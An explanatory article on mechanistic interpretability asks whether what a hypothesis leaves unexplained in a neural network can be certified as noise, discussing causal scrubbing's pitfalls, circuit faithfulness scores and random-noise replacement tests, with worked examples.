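# Can the Unexplained Part of a Neural Network's Behaviour Be Certified as Noise?

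## What is left over after an explanation, and in what sense could it be noise?

An artificial neural network takes an input, such as a sentence encoded as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers in a series of layers, and produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a large set of examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from input to input. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so engineers can have a network that works well without being able to explain how it works.

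Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. A hypothesis here is a claim about which of the network's internal computations produce a given behaviour, and how.

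Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an unusually clear example of what an explanation leaves over. They trained 151 very small networks to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They hypothesised that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. This explains most of what the weights do, but the tables of weights also contain small entries that the hypothesis does not account for. Gross and colleagues write that such components "appear to us as 'noise'".

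The residual is what remains of a network's behaviour, activations or weights after subtracting what the hypothesis reproduces. It is unrelated to the "residual stream", the running total to which the layers of many language models add their results. In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether its authors had tried replacing the supposed noise with random numbers. One of them replied with preliminary results, and the reader distinguished residuals that really are noise from behaviour that looks like noise because nobody understands it yet.

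The answer matters because people want to use explanations. The uses that Sharkey and colleagues list include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, predicting what they will do in new situations, and editing their internals. Anyone who relies on an explanation in these ways assumes that the residual will stay unimportant on inputs nobody has tried. If the residual contains a mechanism, that assumption can fail without warning.

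### Outputs, activations and weights

A residual can appear in the network's outputs. Researchers usually measure these with a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. *Causal scrubbing*, a testing method that Redwood Research published in 2022, scrambles whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and compares the loss before and after:

$$\text{percentage of loss recovered} = 100 \times \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

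Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the outputs, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss of the scrambled network, and $L_{\text{network}}$ is the loss of the intact network. With losses of 4.0, 1.6 and 1.0, the hypothesis recovers 80%, and the missing 20% is the residual in the outputs. The score is not a true proportion, because it can fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

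A residual can also appear in the activations, as an activation's true value minus a formula's estimate of it. The best-known case comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few features. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) define the error as $x - \text{Sae}(x)$, the activation minus its reconstruction. They take up an earlier speculation that part of this error reflects something like Gaussian noise, random values that follow a bell curve.

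Replacing a table of numbers in the weights with a simpler one leaves a residual. Any table can be split into a sum of "rank-one" pieces. Within each piece, every row is a multiple of the same row, and the piece's size is called its singular value. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, the largest piece of the table that governs attention between numbers has size about 7800, and the next largest has size 13. The hypothesis covers only the largest piece, so the rest of the table is residual.

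The three are connected, and a made-up layer with two inputs and two activations shows how:

| | Real network | Hypothesis | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first activation | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Weights into the second activation | 1, 2.1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0.1 |
| Activations on the input (1, 3) | 14, 7.3 | 14, 7 | 0, 0.3 |
| Output, if it is the sum of the two | 21.3 | 21 | 0.3 |
| Output, if it is the first minus twice the second | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

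The hypothesis is that the second activation is always half the first. It accounts for 99.96% of the weights, measured by squared entries. If the network then adds the two activations, the hypothesis predicts the output with little error. But if the network subtracts twice the second activation from the first, the hypothesis predicts zero for every input, so the residual is the entire output.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, which they reproduced almost perfectly. They left 33.0% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. A residual that is tiny relative to the total variance can therefore still be large by another measure, so its small size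 is poor evidence that it is noise.

A residual also depends on the kind of explanation researchers consider. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, picked from a fixed family and scored by its errors on a range of causal questions. The "residual risk" is the error left by the best member of the family. When it is high, searching further within the family won't help. Some of what looks like noise when a network is described as a sum of features might have a simple description of another type.

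### Noise without chance

Noise in everyday speech suggests chance: static on a radio line, or the jitter of a measuring instrument. A trained network has nothing of the sort inside it. Write $f(x)$ for what the network computes on the input $x$, and $h(x)$ for what the hypothesis predicts. The residual is

$$r(x) = f(x) - h(x),$$

and if $f$ and $h$ are fixed functions, so is $r$. Anyone who has the weights can predict the residual perfectly, by running the network and subtracting.

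A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to two sources. The first is sampling, in which the network computes a probability for each possible next word and separate software then picks a word at random using those probabilities. The second is the load on a shared server. The number of requests the server processes together can change the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result. The network's pass from input to output gives identical results when the whole batch of requests is identical. Neither source has much to do with what an interpretability hypothesis leaves out.

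"Noise" must therefore mean something other than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* offers a useful distinction: chance belongs to the process that produces an outcome, while randomness, in the sense of disorder, can belong to the product. Either can occur without the other. A researcher who wants a random sample of incomes can choose everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7. This choice involves no chance, but the sample is as good as random as long as birth minutes have no connection with income. Conversely, tosses of a fair coin are chance events, but they can produce an orderly run of a hundred heads.

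A network is partly a product of chance, since training normally starts from randomly drawn weights. But this doesn't settle whether the unexplained part of its behaviour is noise, because training may have made use of some of those random values.

Researchers often treat a fixed residual as if it were chance, for convenience. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) study methods that explain a prediction by hiding parts of the input and fitting a linear formula to the results. They separate true randomness, such as units that switch off at random, from the "deterministic residual" that arises because the network is not linear. They call that residual structured interference, but model it as Gaussian noise, as a worst case for calculating how much each query can reveal. This assumption about $r$ is reasonable in a calculation, but it provides no evidence about what $r$ contains.

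### Four senses of "noise"

Even if a residual is never due to chance, someone who calls it noise could still mean that it is harmless, independent, incompressible or indistinguishable from noise. One of these claims can be true of a residual when another is false.

A residual is *harmless* if replacing it leaves the measured behaviour unchanged. Replacing part of a network's computation to see whether it mattered is called ablation, and the verdict can depend on what goes in:

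- Zero ablation sets the part to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation gives it the value it takes on another input, chosen at random.
- Pessimal ablation gives it the worst possible value. Gross and colleagues point out that a proof about a network's performance has to do this with everything the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

*Causal scrubbing* includes an invented example in which the choice of ablation method determines whether a component appears to matter. A network normally uses components 1 and 2, but falls back on component 3 if component 2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of component 2 triggers the fallback, so performance hardly changes and component 2 looks irrelevant. Resample ablation replaces component 2's output with its output on a different input, which doesn't trigger the fallback, so performance drops.

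Some users only need the residual to be harmless, and researchers can check that directly on the inputs they have. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the four numbers, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. But a harmless residual can still be full of structure. Suppose one layer of a language model marks every second word of a text, and no later layer uses the mark. The pattern is regular, yet deleting it would not change the model's output. It would start to matter if further training produced a layer that used it.

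A residual is *independent* if it is statistically unrelated to the input's features and to the rest of the computation. Since $r$ is a function of the input, it cannot be independent of the input as a whole unless it is constant, so the claim means little until someone lists the features. Even then, it is easy to get wrong. Suppose that half of all sentences are French, half are questions, and the two properties are statistically unrelated. Let the residual be +1 when a sentence has both properties or neither, and −1 otherwise. Neither property alone helps predict the residual, but together they determine it.

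How the unexplained part relates to the rest of the computation also matters for ablation. A network that stores two features in one neuron makes small errors when the features interfere. Researchers can treat these errors as noise and resample them, but according to *Causal scrubbing* this works only if the error is "actually unstructured". If another part of the network partly cancels the errors, resampling breaks the cancellation and makes the network perform worse.

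Averages can also hide a dependence. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) lists typical signs of a structured residual, including failures that recur in one subgroup while overall performance looks acceptable, and patterns over time that disappear in pooled data. The paper claims only that a residual that is weak, random and doesn't recur may be compatible with noise.

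A residual is *incompressible* if no description of it is much shorter than listing it. As the philosopher Thomas Icard explains in *Stanford Magazine*, the mathematical theory of Kolmogorov complexity uses this notion to measure randomness without relying on probability. An object is random to the extent that it has no short description. The idea is attractive here because an explanation is a kind of short description, so an incompressible residual would have nothing left to explain.

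A residual can matter even if it contains no undiscovered algorithm. Imagine a network that has memorised a directory of randomly assigned telephone numbers. A hypothesis might explain how it recognises a name and formats the reply, but leave the digits, which are the part callers care about, in the residual. No rule generates the digits, so no description shorter than the full list will reproduce them, yet replacing them would ruin every answer.

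A further difficulty is that the networks are deterministic. The networks of Gross and colleagues accept $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, different inputs, but by the dimensions given in the paper each has only 8,320 weights. A complete table of a network's departures from the hypothesis would have millions of entries, all of which can be computed from the weights and the hypothesis. The residual, as a table of outputs, must therefore be compressible. The interesting question is whether it has a description much shorter than the weights.

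Finally, a residual is *indistinguishable* from noise if no test within a stated budget or class can separate it from a random draw. The claim must specify which tests count and which recipe for random numbers (the null model) serves as the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Richard von Mises with an early version of the idea: a sequence is random if no admissible betting system can profit from it. Von Mises left "admissible" vague, and Alonzo Church later narrowed it to systems that a gambler could compute.

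Whether a residual counts as noise depends on which tests it has to pass. For example, writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another without gaps, gives a sequence that begins 011011100101110111. In the long run, every block of digits of a given length appears equally often, so the sequence passes any test that only counts such blocks, yet anyone who knows the rule can predict every digit. Inspecting the residual by eye is also a weak test. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people see patterns in random data and miss them in data that are not random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A bell curve in the leftover weights is weak evidence of noise too, because sorting the weights from smallest to largest would create an obvious pattern without changing the curve.

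## How can a hypothesis miss part of the behaviour and still score well?

Researchers often sum up how well a hypothesis fits in one number, such as the percentage of loss recovered. A high number doesn't show that whatever the hypothesis leaves out is noise. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, designed causal scrubbing as a strict way to produce such a number, but its own researchers and others who tried the method found several ways for a false or incomplete hypothesis to score well.

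### How causal scrubbing works

If a component of a network doesn't use some detail of the input, changing that detail shouldn't affect what the component contributes. Causal scrubbing applies this reasoning to a whole hypothesis by replacing activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

Researchers begin by drawing the network as a graph of computations and the hypothesis as a simpler graph, and they state which parts of the two correspond. *Causal scrubbing* uses the example of a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and component C don't matter. The test then goes as follows:

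1. Pick a reference input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer for this input will decide the loss.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. D should be true for (5, 6, 7), so draw a random input for which D should also be true, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Treat (1, 9, 2) as the reference for the components that feed D. A should be false for it, so draw any input whose first number is 3 or less. B should be true, so draw any input whose second number is greater than 3.
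4. Wherever a component doesn't matter under the hypothesis, use its activation on a randomly chosen input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

The test swaps in only activations that the network produces on real inputs. Redwood prefers this over mean ablation, which can make a component that does nothing useful look important. For example, if setting a component to its average happens to push a network's numerical answers up, the ablation will make the answers worse on data where the network already guesses too high and better on data where it guesses too low.

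### What the scores looked like

Redwood tried the method on a small network that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The network was right 99.99% of the time on random strings. Redwood hypothesised that it relies on three attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Under this hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

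| | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Which three heads matter, and what they check | 0.30 | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% |
| Constant guess, ignoring the string | 0.573 | 87% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% |

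The 72% comes from putting the losses into the formula for the percentage of loss recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{4.30 - 1.22}{4.30 - 0.0003} \approx 72$$

This score is less impressive than it sounds. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a program that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573, less than half that of the scrubbed network. By the same formula, this program would recover 87% of the loss without using the parentheses at all. The scale is generous because its zero point is the loss after the network's answers are shuffled. That loss is very high, since shuffling the answers of a very confident network makes it confidently wrong.

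The combined hypothesis has some value despite its low score. The scrubbed network still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss was high because it assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Redwood's researchers expected that rescaling its probabilities would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess.

One of these experiments tested a residual directly. The researchers used a formula to estimate the output of a first-layer head from the share of parentheses that are open. They split that output into the estimate and a residual, then replaced the residual with the one from another, randomly chosen string. The loss was 0.53 with the split and 0.55 without it, so the residual was harmless on this dataset.

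Redwood's second test case was a two-layer language model with "induction heads", which continue repeated phrases. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and predicts "ley", which followed it. In the standard account, the head searches for the current piece of text, compares it with a record of what came just before each earlier position, and copies what it finds at the match. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested these claims separately and together. The claim about what the head searches for recovered 51% of the loss, the claim about what it compares this with 79%, and the claim about what it copies 90%, but all three together recovered only 35%.

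The researchers then added detail to the hypothesis. Letting the induction heads use the average effect of every first-layer head raised the combined score to 62%, and letting them compare the last three pieces of text raised it to 76%. Exempting several first-layer heads from scrubbing raised it to 91%. The researchers weren't satisfied with this version because it claimed too little about what those heads do. A more specific version recovered 86%.

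These percentages can't be compared with the ones for parentheses, because they use a different zero point. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on the chosen text, and 0% meant a loss of 0.213, the result of feeding the induction heads an unrelated text. The naive hypothesis scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. If the zero point had been the loss with shuffled answers, and that loss had been 5 (a made-up figure), the same hypothesis would have scored 99%.

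In a comment on *Causal scrubbing*, a co-author later wrote that their biggest regret about the research was thinking they knew how to interpret these scores. They would have been inclined to consider an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but even a false hypothesis can score 100%.

### Errors that cancel out

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes experiments on small artificial computations whose workings the researchers already knew. Causal scrubbing often did well. In one experiment, the computation added four digits in a particular order, and the researchers tested all 24 possible hypotheses about the order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, and the other hypotheses did worse the more of the computation they got wrong.

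The trouble came when the computation itself made mistakes. Another one received a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, and was supposed to output their sum. It actually output the sum plus 2, so its error was always 2. The researchers tested the false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant, which allowed the test to replace that number at random:

- In a quarter of cases, 1 became −1. This lowered the output by 2 and happened to remove the error.
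- In another quarter, −1 became 1, which raised the error to 4.
- In the remaining half, the number stayed the same and so did the error of 2.

The average error was 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled answers gave an error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovered (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100% of the loss, even though scrubbing had changed half the outputs.

This kind of cancellation can only happen in a network that makes mistakes, because a network with zero loss has no errors for a swap to remove by chance. Language models are never close to zero loss on ordinary text, so they have many errors that a swap could remove.

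The effects of different components on the loss can also cancel out. Networks sometimes contain a useful rule of thumb and other components that suppress it where it doesn't apply. Suppose the rule lowers the loss by 0.5 on some dataset, the components that suppress it raise the loss by 0.2, and an undiscovered mechanism lowers it by 0.2. A hypothesis that includes only the rule will predict an improvement of 0.5, the same as the whole network's, so it will get a perfect score despite leaving out both the suppression and the undiscovered mechanism.

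### Noise that shrinks when it is resampled

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* considers a neuron that stores two interfering features. It rewrites the network's output as a separate contribution from each feature plus an error term for the interference, then replaces the error term with one from another, randomly chosen input. The errors now fall on the wrong inputs, but they are just as large on average, so the loss barely changes. The hypothesis that the network tracks two features and makes random errors therefore scores well, as it should.

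The arithmetic of variance shows why this fails when the error is related to something else in the network. For two quantities $a$ and $b$ that add up to an error,

$$\text{Var}(a + b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b),$$

where the variance measures how large the fluctuations are and the covariance measures how far the two quantities move together. Taking $a$ and $b$ from different random inputs deletes the last term.

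Suppose $a$ is interference with a variance of 1, and the network partly corrects for it elsewhere with $b = -a/2$. The network's true error is $a + b = a/2$, which has a variance of 0.25. Resampling $a$ and $b$ separately gives a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, five times as much, so the score drops and the researchers learn that they have missed something.

The test can also do the opposite and shrink the noise. Suppose an error with a variance of 1 is written as the sum of two equal halves. Each half has a variance of 0.25, but they are perfectly correlated, so their sum still has a variance of 1. If a hypothesis lets the test draw the halves from different inputs, the total falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With ten equal parts, it would fall to 0.1. When the loss is the squared error, halving the variance this way lowers the loss by 0.5, so the hypothesis could leave out a real mechanism whose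 absence raises the loss by 0.5 and still get the same score.

Researchers can do this by accident, because they have to decide which of the unimportant activations should come from the same random input. In one of Redwood's experiments on the parenthesis checker, drawing a layer's outputs at different positions from separate strings gave a better loss than drawing them all from the same string.

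### A false hypothesis that gives away the answer

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* also describes a guessing game in which a hypothesis improves the network's performance by being wrong. The network receives a number and must guess the last binary digit of the number's hash, the output of a function that scrambles the number thoroughly. It can also answer "I don't know", which scores 0. A correct guess scores 2 in EASY mode and 10 in HARD mode, while a wrong guess scores −1 and −20 respectively. The two modes are equally common.

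The network can't compute hashes. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in EASY mode and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 in HARD mode. The best policy is to guess in EASY mode and say "I don't know" in HARD mode, which earns an average of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

Now take the false hypothesis that the network guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing may swap any two inputs that should lead to the same output under this hypothesis:

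- For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half the replacements are other HARD inputs, on which the network says "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which it guesses 1. That is the correct answer to the original HARD input, so it scores 10. The average is 5.
- For an EASY input, half the replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, which is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average. The other half are HARD inputs, on which the network says "I don't know". The average is 0.25.

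The scrubbed network scores (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real network's score. It scores higher without having learned to compute hashes, because the test uses the correct answers to choose the replacements, and that choice passes the answers on to the network.

A researcher would probably be suspicious of a score this far above that of the intact network. Smaller leaks are more dangerous because they can offset something the hypothesis has missed and bring the total close to 100%. As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis and checking whether the score changes.

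### Hypotheses that claim too little

A hypothesis can also score well without explaining much. In the parenthesis experiments, one hypothesis was simply that the network's output indicates whether the string is balanced. This is true but gives no information about how the network works, yet it recovered 100% of the loss. Under this hypothesis, the test can swap the output on one balanced string for the output on another, which has almost no effect because the network is nearly always right.

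The same thing can happen in a single part of a larger hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that "this part sorts a list" is equally compatible with several sorting algorithms. A researcher with one algorithm in mind may think a perfect score confirms it, although the test never examined the steps. If the algorithms give the same results on the test data but different results elsewhere, the interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

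Vague claims about what a component detects can also score well, for a similar reason. Redwood's first hypothesis about the parenthesis checker was that two heads compare the numbers of open and closed parentheses. This hypothesis scored 88%, and no one could have told from that figure that something was missing. Adding the claim that the heads also check the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them.

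### Mechanisms that rarely act

Finally, an average can hide a mechanism that matters a lot on very few inputs. Suppose a hypothesis leaves out a mechanism that acts on one input in a million. On that input, the scrubbed network's loss is 10 nats higher than the real network's, so it gives the correct answer about 22,000 times less probability. The average loss rises by only 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats. On the scale of the parenthesis checker, that is about 0.0002% of the loss recovered.

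The researchers would be unlikely to detect even this effect. Redwood estimated each loss in its parenthesis experiment from 2,000 scrubbed inputs, and a sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million input. The standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.07, thousands of times larger than the effect.

Causal scrubbing also has difficulty with rare inputs, because it can only swap in inputs from the dataset. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions. There is probably only one such text on the web, so the test has nothing to swap it with.

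### Should a test compare losses or outputs?

Researchers would notice many of these problems if they compared the scrubbed network's outputs with the real network's on each input. Redwood chose to compare average losses instead. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains that if noise drives part of a network's behaviour, researchers can match every output only by explaining the noise too. They would even have to explain the outputs of a network with random, untrained weights.

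A reader objected with an example. Suppose a network has learned to output sin(x), and researchers test it on unusual data where the right answer is always 0. They find a hypothesis that recovers 100% of the loss, but the scrubbed network outputs cos(x). Over a full cycle, sin²(x) and cos²(x) both average 0.5, so the two functions have the same mean squared error, even though the average squared difference between them is 1. The reader suggested preferring hypotheses that come close to the network's outputs as well as its loss.

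The reply made three points:

- Researchers can choose the measure to suit their question. Someone who wants to know why the network outputs sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x). Someone who measures the error on the unusual data is asking why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does equally badly.
- Matching outputs doesn't guarantee completeness. A network might compute sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), using three components. A hypothesis that mentions only the first component matches every output and misses the other two.
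- People usually care about the loss and rarely care about the distance between two sets of outputs, and matching the outputs brings back the need to explain noise.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a defender of average loss argued that if interference is random, understanding it won't help predict whether the network's main mechanism will work on new data. A critic replied that a mechanism can leave the average loss unchanged on one dataset but be crucial on another. For instance, a leftover memorised circuit might look like harmless noise in testing and then ruin the network's performance on unfamiliar inputs.

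The critic has the stronger argument about residuals. Average loss ignores much of the unexplained variation in the outputs, so a high score is weak evidence that this variation is noise. It is a reasonable measure for someone who already has grounds for thinking so. Matching outputs is a stricter test, but the example with three components shows that an incomplete hypothesis can pass it too.

### Do newer scores support the claims made from them?

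Much recent research looks for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can perform a task when researchers ablate everything else. The usual measure of a circuit is its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{network}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $m$ is an average score on the task, often how strongly the network favours the right answer over a wrong one. "Empty" means the researchers have ablated everything. The formula has the same form as the percentage of loss recovered and shares many of its weaknesses.

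Researchers don't agree on how to measure faithfulness. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates two goals that had both been called faithfulness: finding a circuit that performs well, and finding one that behaves like the full network. The score also depends on the type of ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured the faithfulness of a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2 as 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier research which concluded that such scores reflect researchers' choices of method as much as the circuit.

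Faithfulness scores can mislead even when they are used only to compare circuits, where their absolute values matter less. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness sometimes ranks a worse circuit above a better one of the same size. In one setting, with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit in each misranked pair performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new data than the other circuit.

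Two very different circuits can also be almost equally faithful on the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness. In that case, neither circuit's faithfulness score can establish that it is the mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ablating a circuit supports only the narrow claim that this ablation changed the network's behaviour in this way, on average, on these prompts. Claims that the circuit is the only mechanism, or that it will matter on other prompts, need further evidence.

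Looking at inputs one by one helps, but it can create false alarms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines a measure that divides the circuit's score on each input by the network's score. Suppose the network barely favours the right answer, with a score of 0.01, and the circuit scores 0.05. The ratio is 5, which suggests a large error, but the difference is only 0.04. The paper concludes that large discrepancies on such inputs are an artefact of the measure and don't indicate a serious defect in the circuit.

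Zhang and colleagues avoided these ratios by checking whether circuits give the same answers as the network, including when the network is wrong. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With mean ablation, the circuit that scored 0.956 agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the sentences that GPT-2 got right, but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors.

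They then looked for the missing errors in what the circuit leaves out, and found that part of the residual came from a mechanism. On 26,000 new sentences, GPT-2 made 225 errors, and the circuit reproduced 32 of them. After the researchers restored some of the omitted attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, it reproduced 169. Restoring similar numbers of randomly chosen heads didn't work as well, and in some cases the researchers could trace how the restored heads led GPT-2 to a specific wrong name.

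The extra heads reproduced 137 more errors, but they also reduced agreement on the sentences that GPT-2 got right by 0.41 percentage points, or about 106 sentences. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about 31 sentences in 26,000, or 0.1%, so an average would have shown almost none of these changes.

Networks tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied. A small disturbance can then change the answer, so a circuit might fail to reproduce errors even if it isn't missing a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For GPT-2 on these sentences, the circuits still reproduced errors less often than these correct answers. But for Llama 3.1, a larger model, on difficult science questions, one circuit reproduced 54.9% of errors and only 46.7% of close correct answers, though it reproduced 80.0% of correct answers overall.

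## What does replacing the residual with random noise show?

A reader asked Gross and colleagues about replacing their supposed noise with random numbers, which would be a statistical test. If the residual is noise, the original network should perform like one more random draw.

### How the test works

The test has four steps:

1. Split the activations or weights into the part that the hypothesis reproduces and the residual.
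2. Choose a null model (the recipe for random noise) and measure whatever the recipe needs to know about the residual, such as its average size.
3. Draw noise from the recipe, put it in place of the residual, and measure the network's performance.
4. Repeat this many times and see where the original network ranks among the draws.

If $k$ out of $N$ draws perform at least as well as the original network, the probability of such a high rank for a network that is just another draw is

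$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 draws that all perform worse, this is 1 in 100.

Suppose the original network answers 99.0% of questions correctly. If it scores between 97.8% and 98.4% across random draws of noise in place of the residual, the network must have been using some structure in the residual that the noise lacks. If it scores between 98.9% and 99.1% instead, replacing the residual barely changes accuracy on the tested inputs, but the residual may still contain a mechanism that those inputs never trigger.

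The draws can also score higher than the original network, at 99.4% for example. This too shows that the residual has structure, because it does more harm than random noise of the same size. A residual made up of the attention heads that led GPT-2 to wrong names might produce this result.

Replacing a residual with random noise disturbs the network more than deleting it. If the residual has length 1, deleting it moves the activation by 1, while replacing it with unrelated noise of the same length moves the activation by about $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.4, because the replacement both removes the residual and adds the noise. Researchers who study the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore often compare the damage from deleting the error with the damage from adding noise of the same length to the intact activation.

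### Which noise is the right comparison?

The result depends on which properties of the residual the noise shares:

| Replacement | What it keeps | What a difference in performance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | The residual's size on each input | The residual's direction matters |
| Bell-curve noise with the same covariance | How much the residual varies in each direction | There is structure beyond this variation, or a link to the input |
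| Residual from another input | Everything except the link to the input | The residual carries information about its input |
| Shuffled weights | The values in a table of weights | The arrangement of the values matters |

Almost any residual will differ from randomly directed noise. Suppose activations have 768 coordinates but vary mainly along 100 directions, and later layers respond only to those. On average, only 100/768, or 13%, of the noise's squared length will lie along those directions. A residual of the same length that lies entirely within them will do more damage, even if it is otherwise patternless.

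A change in the network's behaviour after the replacement is more informative when the noise shares more of the residual's properties, but such noise also keeps more of the residual's structure. Noise that shared every property would be the residual itself, so the residual would pass the test whatever it contained.

Resampling the residual from another input, as causal scrubbing does, can preserve a whole mechanism. Suppose the residual contains the marks on every second word from the earlier example, and a later layer uses them to count words. If researchers replace the residual with one from the same positions in another text, the marks stay in the same places and performance doesn't change. Replacing it with random noise would erase the marks, and the counting would fail.

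Implementation details that seem irrelevant can produce a large difference. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared an SAE variant with a null model, using 13 training runs of each. The share of variance they explained differed by 51 standard deviations, but their implementations also differed in five details, including whether the random starting values came from a uniform or a normal distribution. With all five matched, the difference was 0.0003, or 0.3 standard deviations.

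### Four standard deviations from random

Gross and colleagues compared the residual with random noise in one of their networks for picking the largest of four numbers. The table that governs its attention is the product of four smaller tables of weights. After they removed the largest one or two rank-one pieces from each of the four, the remaining entries closely followed a bell curve.

They then replaced these entries with random values, multiplied the four tables together, and recorded the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the result. This difference limits how far the residual can shift the network's attention from one number to another.

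| | Largest difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Real residual | just under 1.85 |
| Shuffled entries | 1.31 ± 0.13 |
| Random values from a bell curve | 1.31 ± 0.14 |

The real residual was about 4 standard deviations above the average of the random draws. Shuffling changes only the positions of the entries, so the excess must come from how they are arranged, which the bell curves did not show.

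This quantity is a maximum, and maxima often follow a lopsided curve with a longer upper tail than a bell curve. Under the Gumbel distribution, the standard curve for maxima, a value this high would occur by chance about once in 300 draws, compared with about once in 30,000 under a bell curve. Gross and colleagues used only 100 draws, so they couldn't measure such small probabilities directly. The residual is still unlikely to be a typical random draw.

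One author mentioned this result in reply to the reader's question, and thought the probable cause was that training on random lists puts more weight on large maxima than on small ones. In 94% of lists, the largest of the four numbers is at least 32. However, this weighting would seem to make errors smaller for large maxima, and the errors are larger for large numbers.

The paper suggests a slightly different explanation, which fits this pattern better. When the largest number is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, by about 15 on average for a maximum of 60 but only about 5 for a maximum of 20. A small error in attention is less likely to matter when the gap is wide, so training puts less pressure on the network to remove it. If so, the residual's structure reflects where errors matter less, not a hidden mechanism.

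The residual is also small compared with what the hypothesis explains. On the same scale, the network's attention score rises by about 7 on average from one number to the next. A shift of 1.85 would not normally reverse the order of two numbers, so the residual can be harmless even if it is distinguishable from noise.

The comparison with random draws was made for only one network, and it measures the size of the residual, not accuracy. Across all 151 networks, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The residual tables had nearly the same overall size in every network, so random draws would probably have given about 1.31 each time. The residuals in other networks may therefore have been much closer to random than in this one, or much further from random.

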